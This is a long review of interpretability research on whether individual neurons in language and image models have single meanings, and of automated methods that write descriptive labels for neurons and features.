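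A coherent list of top examples is weak evidence for a label unless random directions do worse on the same test. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods produce plausible explanations for untrained networks. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

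The finding that random directions do as well as neurons may not carry over to MLP neurons. An MLP layer applies Swish to each hidden unit separately, which makes the individual units special in a way that the coordinates of a layer's output are not. The lesson about corpora does carry over, though a mixed corpus can reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next word and drew their top examples from the Pile. Each set of examples came from at least two of the Pile's sub-corpora, so one narrow kind of text could not account for the whole pattern.

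### Why researchers turned to features

Researchers mainly explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause. A network could also have enough neurons for its concepts but store them in directions that don't line up with single neurons.

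*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, illustrates superposition with five concepts in two neurons. In a regular version of that arrangement, the five concepts point in directions 72° apart around a circle whose two axes are the neurons' activations. The network reads each concept with a dot product:

- The concept that is present gets a reading of 1.
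- Its two neighbours get cos 72°, or about 0.31.
- The other two get cos 144°, or about −0.81.

A threshold of 0.5 identifies the right concept as long as only one is present. If two concepts that are not neighbours occur together, each gets a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the concept between them gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The network then misses both concepts that are present and detects one that is absent. But if each concept occurs independently on 1% of tokens, any given pair occurs together on one token in 10,000, so the network can represent three extra concepts with only rare mistakes.

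Both neurons in this example help represent several concepts, so neither has a single meaning. The grouping is also largely arbitrary, because many others would work about as well, as long as concepts that interfere with each other rarely occur together. If real networks do this, a better label for a neuron won't help, and researchers first have to recover the hidden directions, which sparse autoencoders try to do.

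Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that seemed to support this view. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used one language model to explain another's neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

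Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It compared the model's neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder. For 82% of the features, even the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In a random sample of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons were much harder to interpret than the features and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The low correlations show that most of the features were not copies of neurons, but they don't show which of the two the model relies on.

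*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found comparable evidence in AlexNet, an influential early image classifier. It compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components captured more of what the network does and were easier for people to understand.

Features also have a drawback. The second network only approximates the first, so feature labels cannot describe whatever its reconstruction loses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction into a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

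### Small circuits made of neurons

The first major result of 2026 in favour of analysing single neurons concerned circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a particular task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each sentence, they measured this preference as the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

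To choose the neurons, the team estimated how much each one contributed to this difference in 300 pairs of sentences. They treated the nonlinear steps of the network as fixed multipliers for a given sentence, so a single backward pass through the network gave an estimate for every neuron. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates, then tested the circuit by real ablation on 40 new pairs:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit left − score with everything ablated) / (normal score − score with everything ablated)

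completeness = (score with only the circuit ablated − score with everything ablated) / (normal score − score with everything ablated)

Here ablation means replacing activations with their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can still do the task when the rest of the network is ablated. Its completeness should be 0, despite the name, because ablating the circuit leaves the network unable to do the task.

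A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Circuits of the same size built from sparse-autoencoder features did no better. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons favoured features because they treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons. Circuits built from these coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from hidden units.

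This is causal evidence, but only about a narrow question. The circuit only has to account for the difference between two verb forms, while the average activations of all the other neurons support the rest of the sentence's processing. A small circuit may also be hard to interpret, since 200 polysemantic neurons could produce the same effect.

A second experiment used labels. When the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The team's method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor. Doing this changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals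 of other states. On most of 50 such questions, turning down a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

These results confirm the labels of several groups, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the other 234 might be harder to explain. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

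Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for single neurons among the features learned by transcoders. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 6–37% of all features but 58–83% of feature activations. Researchers who interpreted such features were therefore often interpreting single neurons.

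The team also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points. In the transcoders with 32,000 features, 9,800 features had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. This suggests that neurons are the stable part of what a transcoder learns, though with a million features, neuron features made up a smaller share of the matches (10,500 of 22,000).

However, the same study found that neuron features were rare in the early layers of most models, and that transcoders were far better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while for neurons this figure was close to zero. The neuron figure rose to 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons.

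### What does a neuron's job include?

Cammarata goes further in an October 2026 essay, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation. Researchers had found many of the classic polysemantic neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, but with architectural improvements that are standard in later networks. In the new version, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

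Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. This result is the essay's most direct evidence against superposition, although it comes from one family of image models. It also suggests a way to reconcile the essay with the AlexNet study, since AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the same improvements.

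For language models, the essay estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Around 7% do two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% or so are still unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows new branches from what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would look polysemantic on its own, but its history explains the mixture.

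Specialised neurons have some theoretical support. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs on clustered data and found that many neurons were active mainly on one cluster. They also proved that this specialisation can let a network learn from less data than methods that use one shared representation for all inputs. Text is much less neatly clustered, so the proof shows only a possible reason why training would produce such neurons.

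Cammarata, Tigges and three colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, then published a more technical study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first tested how many activations the model needs. On each token, the experts that the router picks in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The team kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%.

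They then looked at what the strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one with a far larger effect on the model than the others. They also wrote descriptions that predict when neurons fire, and they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

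Grouping by connections is better than grouping by topic because two passages that look unrelated can require the same computation. With this grouping, a neuron with one mode does one thing in the network, though the texts that activate it may still be varied.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine a neuron's output rather than its input. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. The questions have no obvious connection, but their answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

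To read what a neuron adds, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed at Anthropic to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation:

1. Change the residual stream slightly at one layer while the model reads a text.
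2. Measure how the final layer changes in response.
3. Average the responses over many texts and positions. The result is a matrix *J* for that layer.
4. Multiply by the unembedding matrix *U*, which turns the final layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

For a neuron with output vector *o*, this gives

token scores = *U* × *J* × *o*

The highest-scoring tokens indicate what the neuron adds when its activation is positive. When its activation is negative, the signs are reversed, as with the "John" neuron.

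Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across neurons and still be interpretable.

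The 1% figure counts concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment, so a neuron that adds "John" for both hackers and evangelists counts as having one concept, even though a count based on inputs would find two. Gurnee and colleagues describe the representations that the J-lens reads as only a small, privileged part of a much larger amount of processing, and *J* is an average that may not fit a particular text. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, predicts that the method will be useful but limited in practice.

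### Replies to the case for neurons

Cammarata's 90% depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one includes, as acknowledged in a footnote to the essay. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines. Raters could count that as three jobs or as one job with offshoots, depending on how strict they are. Cammarata argues that the exact number matters less than whether the things that share a neuron are related. That is a fair point about superposition, but a pipeline has to write a label, and "the Titanic" would be wrong for many of this neuron's activations.

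The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues is a reason to ignore weak activations, since the model predicts text almost as well without them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how far this holds by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep if loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% at 270 million parameters to 21.5% at 27 billion, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

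The group also found that the 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. When its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer reduces the share needed to stay within the limit to 12%. The model is still sparse on these figures, but less so than 7.8% suggests.

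In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group checked why neurons inside experts look so selective. When they grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice depends much less on the token itself.

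A small rise in average loss can also hide serious damage. If the normal loss were 2.0 in natural-log units, a rise of 2.9% would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. The model could be predicting slightly worse everywhere or failing completely on a few rare tasks. Bushnaq raised a related objection to sparse autoencoders in 2024, arguing that a reconstruction could miss half of a model's features, or even nine-tenths, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. The objection also applies to neurons, because both tests average over mostly ordinary text.

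Ordinary text may also be the wrong text to test on. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want to understand models mainly to anticipate unexpected and harmful behaviour, which an everyday corpus may hardly contain. The post recommends testing models on new patterns they have to learn from the prompt, gibberish, strings known to confuse models, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). It also proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would. In their companion piece, Shone and Dunlap test neurons on harmful text, which covers part of this list.

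Some researchers still start from superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published at Anthropic three months before Shone and Dunlap's posts, describes the neurons of language models as polysemantic because each contributes to several features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, all 458,752 neurons read from and write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, researchers could label neurons directly but would still need something like a sparse autoencoder to read what passes between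 the layers.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two camps agree most about strong activations in the later layers of recent models, where neurons are about as readable as learned features according to several independent methods. They disagree about weak activations and about why seemingly unrelated things activate the same neuron. Several experiments could help decide between them.

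Training the same language model several times from different random starting points could help show why neurons have secondary meanings. If superposition is the cause, neurons with the same main meaning in each copy should have different secondary meanings, because many arrangements would have worked equally well. If neurons gain secondary meanings by generalising, those meanings should be related to the main one in every copy, and saved versions from earlier in training should show them developing from it. Shabalin and Piotrowski's repeated training runs don't settle this, because they retrained only the transcoder, not the language model.

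A fairer count of jobs would need raters who don't know whether each example comes from a neuron pole, a sparse-autoencoder feature, a random direction or an untrained network. The examples would come from several corpora and cover the whole activation range. The researchers would decide beforehand what counts as one job and give more weight to activations that change the model's output. The inneratom-ai group has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

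Researchers could also repeat the sparsity test on each kind of text that testingthewaters lists and report the results separately. If removing weak activations doesn't change how the model handles jailbreaks and unfamiliar tasks, there is little reason to label those activations. If it does change the model's behaviour on these inputs while average loss barely moves, labels based on strong activations would miss some of what matters most for safety.

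The clearest evidence for superposition would be a circuit in which later neurons recover a concept from a combination of earlier neurons whose individual roles are unrelated to it. The original example was an image model that appeared to store the concept of a car in a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

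## How does a program write a label for a neuron?

A pipeline chooses its units, which may be neurons, their positive and negative extremes, or sparse-autoencoder features, and then describes each one in words. Most labelling programs show a language model the examples that activate a unit most strongly and ask what they have in common. The answer is often too broad or names something that merely tends to appear alongside what the neuron responds to. Newer methods try to correct this with extra guesses, feedback from the network, the neuron's weights, or examples on which the neuron is barely active.

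### Input-side and output-side labels

An input-side label describes what makes a neuron active, and an output-side label describes what it adds to the residual stream. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Such a neuron might make the next word more likely to be capitalized, or it might help later layers count sentences. The label "full stops" would be correct in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell from it which of the two the neuron does.

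The two kinds of label can differ because a gated neuron has separate vectors for reading and writing. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that reads words about instructions, loyalty and control, and writes words about following, orders and submission, so one label would nearly cover both sides. It also describes a neuron in Google's Gemma 2 2B that reads words about riding, horses and donkeys, but suppresses words about riding and promotes "mother", "father" and "parent". Someone who relied on the input-side label and amplified this neuron to get more text about horses might get less. The "John" neuron of Shone and Dunlap, by contrast, has unrelated inputs and a single output.

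The quickest way to label a unit by its effect on the output is to multiply its output vector by the unembedding matrix and ask a language model to summarise the highest-scoring tokens. This needs no example texts, but it works best in the later layers, where the residual stream is closest to the form the model turns into words. A slower alternative is to change the unit's activation and describe how the model's output changes. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that this method explains some sparse-autoencoder features that other methods don't.

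### Explain, simulate and score

The standard way to write input-side labels comes from the paper behind OpenAI's summary, which has the same title. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, record the neuron's activation on every token and keep the 20 texts with the strongest activations.
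2. Show GPT-4 these texts along with the activations, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation, without the activations, to another copy of GPT-4. This copy, called the simulator, predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some test texts.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The team labelled all 307,200 neurons, but only just over 1,000 had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The average score was 0.151. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. The procedure also took a lot of computation, because a large model had to predict an activation for every token.

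Explanations improved when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and the program revised each explanation after seeing how active the neuron was on them. The team also tried explaining directions across a layer's neurons instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe, but not that the model uses them, because the search adjusted each direction to fit its description.

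### More guesses and a cheaper judge

In October 2024, the research lab Transluce published labels for every neuron of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, kept the same basic loop but made it cheap enough to try many descriptions per neuron:

1. Run the model on a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. Keep the passages with the most positive and the most negative activations, in separate sets.
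2. Show 10 to 20 passages from one set to an explainer model, with the active tokens marked, and sample 25 descriptions. Vary the passages to make the descriptions more diverse.
3. Have a simulator predict the activations on 25 new passages, 20 of which are among the neuron's strongest and five of which are random.
4. Keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

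The team trained GPT-4o-mini as the explainer, using the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the simulator to predict activations directly, which let them use a much smaller model than GPT-4.

Extra guesses helped with one neuron in the model's last layer. A description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The explainer's first guess was based on the meaning of words such as "stable", but the neuron seems to respond to their spelling, so a program that stopped after one guess could easily have kept the wrong label.

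Labelling the whole model in both directions cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On 100 random neurons, the automated labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert, one of the paper's authors. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the program had 25 tries. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions in the program's style. With a simulator without this training, the automated labels scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34. The program therefore seems about as good as an expert who spends under four minutes on each neuron.

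When the method fails, the cause is typically the choice of passages. Both the explainer and the simulator work mainly with a neuron's strongest activations, but Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour depended on weaker ones, which the labels might not describe. They also saw neurons with Bible-related labels activate on unrelated text.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

For polysemantic neurons, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, divide the work among several language-model agents, which write a separate description for each apparent meaning. (Tigges and colleagues also had agents write their descriptions.) The procedure is:

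1. Collect the passages on which the neuron is most active, from chatbot conversations and web text.
2. Have GPT-4o write broad explanations that keep every plausible clue.
3. Split these explanations into single conditions, each of which begins "This neuron activates when".
4. Turn each condition into a vector that represents its meaning, group similar vectors together, and keep the most central condition in each group.
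5. Have GPT-4o write eight revisions of each remaining description, score them with a simulator, and repeat up to five times. In each round, GPT-4o sees the earlier versions and their scores.

The revisions raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in each of the 12 layers tested, which came from three models. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 0.453 to 0.508. However, the paper scores NeuronScope only against the same program without its last step, and compares it with Transluce's method only through examples. The team chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so the scores may not apply to neurons that are active less often.

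The last step takes a lot of computation. Llama neurons had about five descriptions each on average, so a full set of revisions would require about 200 simulations, compared with Transluce's 25 for each direction.

More importantly, the program groups statements about the activations, not the activations themselves. Two descriptions can therefore end up in different groups even if they apply to the same passages. This seems to have happened with a Llama neuron that responds to the names of towns. Transluce's method described it as active on certain American cities with a university or similar institution, such as Corvallis, Fort Collins and Rolla. NeuronScope produced three descriptions:

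- the word "Rolla"
- places linked to a notable institution, event or characteristic
- any town, city or other populated place in the world

These three descriptions are versions of one idea, from very narrow to very broad. The program's typical error is to split one meaning into several, so the number of descriptions is not a reliable count of a neuron's meanings.

### Reading the weights

ROTATE, the method of Avrahamy and colleagues, looks for a neuron's meanings in its weights instead of its activations. It relies on an observation about neurons that other researchers had already linked to a single concept. If the output vector of such a neuron is converted into token scores, a few tokens stand far apart from the rest. Kurtosis measures how strongly such extremes dominate:

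kurtosis = mean of ((*z* − *μ*) / *σ*)⁴ − 3

where *z* is a token's score and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 0. If one token in 1,000 had a score of 1 and the others had 0, the kurtosis would be about 995. In two older language models, the median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% and 95% of random neurons from the same layers.

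A neuron with low kurtosis might therefore be a mixture of several directions that each have high kurtosis. ROTATE searches for them as follows:

1. Take one of the neuron's weight vectors, *w*, and reflect it at random to get a new vector *v* of the same length.
2. Adjust the reflection gradually to make this quantity as small as possible: 1 − cos(*v*, *w*) − *λ* × log(1 + kurtosis of *v*'s token scores).
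3. Save *v* as a "vocabulary channel", hide the tokens with the most extreme scores so that the search can't find them again, and start over. Do this 50 times.
4. Have a language model describe each channel from its top 50 tokens and a few example passages.
5. Combine the descriptions of the gate and input channels into one label for positive activations and another for negative ones.

In step 2, the cosine term keeps *v* pointing in nearly the same direction as *w*, so that the search doesn't end at an unrelated concept. The other term rewards high kurtosis, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms.

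The search never runs the model, but step 4 uses recorded activations, so the worded labels still depend partly on a corpus. The paper reports that the search takes 6.7 hours for a layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one H100, a high-end AI chip, but its figure for the time needed to find one channel implies more than 25 hours.

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B shows what the method can add. It activates positively on comparison operators in computer code and on text about plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". The channels of its gate and input vectors include "negative, positive" and "until", which match these two uses. The output channels show that a positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and closing brackets, while a negative activation promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". This neuron's input-side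 and output-side labels largely agree once the two signs are separated.

A text may match only one of a neuron's input channels, so the input label is a list of alternatives. But the output channels all contribute at once, because the neuron adds its whole output vector every time.

Avrahamy and colleagues looked up each channel's top tokens in the token scores of the original gate vector. Of these tokens, 97.1% ranked outside the top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to that of random tokens. The team takes this as evidence that the channels reveal words that a direct reading of the vector misses. The result also raises doubts about the channels, because a direct reading can't confirm most of them and the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

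The experiments are moderately encouraging. A language model wrote sentences that matched each channel's description, and the team compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on neutral sentences. The neuron was clearly more active on the matching sentences for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer. When the team split the same neurons into sparse-autoencoder features instead, the range was 33% to 49%. To test the output side, they removed one channel from a neuron's output vector and had the model put the remaining vector into words. The channel's own tokens became 87% to 90% rarer, while those of other channels became slightly more common.

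The team also compared ROTATE's complete labels with Transluce's on 150 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model read a passage on which the neuron was active and chose the label that explained it better. It chose ROTATE's label in 63–69% of the comparisons on passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, which Transluce's method was not designed to cover. ROTATE also beat a simpler method that combines the 20 strongest passages with the top tokens of the gate and input vectors, but the two were nearly tied on the strongest passages.

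These comparisons favour broad labels. The judge was given only passages on which the neuron was active, so labels were not penalised for also covering text on which the neuron is inactive, and ROTATE's labels draw on up to 50 channel descriptions. The method's other main weakness is that it finds only meanings that correspond to words, so it would miss neurons that adjust the model's confidence or track a token's position.

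### Outlined objects and hierarchies of concepts

Image models can't be labelled from a vocabulary in this way, but people have outlined and named the objects in large collections of photographs. Network Dissection, a 2017 method by Bau and colleagues, made use of these outlines. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, credit it with pioneering the automatic labelling of neurons. It works like this:

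1. Run the network on images in which people have outlined and named each object.
2. Mark the area of each image where the neuron's activation is above a threshold.
3. For each concept, calculate how well its outlines match the marked areas: overlap = pixels in both / pixels in either.
4. Use the concept with the largest overlap as the label.

Suppose a neuron marks 10,000 pixels, the outlines of cars cover 12,000, and 6,000 pixels belong to both. The overlap is 6,000 / 16,000, or 0.375. The calculation takes little compute, but the outlines take a lot of human work, and the label can only be a concept that someone has outlined. If a neuron detects wheels but the collection has outlines only for whole cars, the best available label may be "car", even though the overlap would be low because a wheel fills only a small part of a car.

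Concept induction needs only a list of the objects in each image, together with a hierarchy of concepts in which, for example, a bus is a kind of motor vehicle and a motor vehicle is a kind of vehicle. Its steps are:

1. Sort the images into those on which the neuron is active and those on which it isn't.
2. Link the objects in each image to their place in the hierarchy.
3. Search the hierarchy for the concept that best separates the two groups. A simple score is the share of images that the concept sorts correctly.
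4. Use the best concept, or a logical combination of concepts, as the label.

Suppose a neuron is active on ten images of buses, lorries and taxis, four of which show buses, and inactive on ten images of bicycles, sailing boats and horse-drawn carts. The candidate labels would get these scores:

| Concept | Active images it fits | Inactive images it leaves out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.70 |
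| Motor vehicle | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Vehicle | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.50 |

Both "motor vehicle" and "vehicle" fit all ten active images, so the program uses the inactive images to choose between them. The search can be slow in a large hierarchy, and it fails if the hierarchy or the lists of objects lack the right concept. For example, a neuron that responds to stripes would be hard to label from lists that name only objects.

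### How contrasting examples narrow a label

Contrasting examples can also help programs that write labels in free text. The most useful examples closely resemble the images that activate the neuron most strongly, but barely activate it themselves. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasting examples both to suggest labels and to choose among the suggestions. In this paper, "neuron" means either a channel of an image classifier or a sparse-autoencoder feature.

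One example is feature 19065 of a sparse autoencoder trained on an image model. The images that activate it most strongly show women in various settings. Given only these images, a vision-language model, which can process both images and text, produced broad labels about people and their activities. The labels fitted the images, but they would also have fitted most other pictures of people.

The program then paired each strong image with the most similar image on which the feature's activation was below average. Most of the images in this second group showed men. A label about people fits both groups, so it can't explain why the feature responds to only one of them. When the vision-language model had to describe what was present in the first group and absent from the second, its labels consistently focused on women.

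The contrast rules out only explanations that apply to both groups. For example, if most of the women had long hair and most of the men had short hair, the images could not show whether the feature responds to women or to long hair.

To choose among candidate labels, the program uses CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors so that an image ends up close to captions that fit it. The full procedure, abbreviated CSP, is:

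1. Find the 30 images on which the neuron is most active, and a similar but weakly activating partner for each.
2. Convert every image to a CLIP vector of length 1.
3. From each strong image's vector *p*, subtract what it shares with its partner's vector *n*: *v* = *p* − *γ*(*p* · *n*)*n*.
4. Add up the results, giving more weight to images with stronger activations.
5. Choose the candidate label whose CLIP vector matches the total best.

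The number *γ* sets the strength of the subtraction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose a neuron detects cartons, but its strongest images all show cats sitting in cartons. In a simplified version with only two directions at right angles, *p* might be 0.6 carton and 0.8 cat, while the partner image shows only a cat. Then *p* · *n* = 0.8, and the result depends on *γ*:

| *γ* | Carton | Cat | Better label |
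|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Cat |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Carton |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Carton |

A real feature showed the same pattern. Earlier methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider" because nearly all the images that activated it most strongly contained a spider, but generated images of spiders didn't activate it strongly. CSP labelled it "spider web". One of the images that activated it most strongly showed a web with no spider, which supports this label.

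The team tested the labels by generating images of each one and measuring how strongly the images activated the neuron, as a share of its maximum activation. Full-strength CSP averaged 43% across two image classifiers, two sparse autoencoders and three sets of candidate labels. The three earlier methods averaged 41% (CLIP-Dissect), 39% (Linear Explanations) and 38% (SemanticLens). But Linear Explanations did best and CSP came second on a test of how well labels track activations across ordinary images, so CSP's advantage is mainly in finding labels whose generated images activate a neuron strongly.

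When the method fails, it usually subtracts too much. The partners of one elephant feature showed other animals from the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of what identified the elephant as an animal. The program then chose "elephant tree", a plant. With *γ* = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

The same problem arose when the team tested the method on a model that detects skin cancer from photographs. The strong images and their partners had an average similarity of 0.96, and at that similarity a full subtraction leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original. Full-strength CSP scored lowest of all the methods when the candidate labels were only the standard diagnoses, but CSP scored highest with *γ* = 0.5 and extra labels suggested from contrasting images. There is no rule yet for choosing *γ* in advance, so users have to try several values on each new kind of image.

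### Testing guesses on generated images

The labelling methods for images described so far depend on a fixed collection of pictures. A program that can generate new ones can test any label it thinks of. MAIA, a 2024 system that Atkinson and Feucht also describe, gives a language model tools for creating and editing images and lets it design its own experiments on a neuron. LINE has a simpler, fixed loop:

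1. Measure the neuron's activation on images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a standard set of object categories. Start a scoreboard with the five highest-scoring classes and five random ones.
2. Show the scoreboard to a language model and ask for a new concept that might score higher.
3. Generate five images of that concept.
4. Run the network on them and add the concept to the scoreboard with its average activation.
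5. Repeat ten times, ask for one more concept that summarises the top three, and use the highest-scoring concept as the label.

For one neuron, the scoreboard began with "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model inferred that the neuron might be related to exercise, and the loop then produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower, so "weightlifting" remained the label. Across the networks tested, about a quarter of the winning labels were not in the original list of classes.

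Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three earlier methods by generating images of each label and mixing them with unrelated images. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random image of its label than on a random unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Network and training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
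| ResNet18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3, unpublished collection | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

A bug in DnD's original code lowered its scores on the last two networks. LINE also had an advantage in this test, because its search and the evaluation used the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. On a test with real images only, LINE was first overall, but DnD beat it on both networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places.

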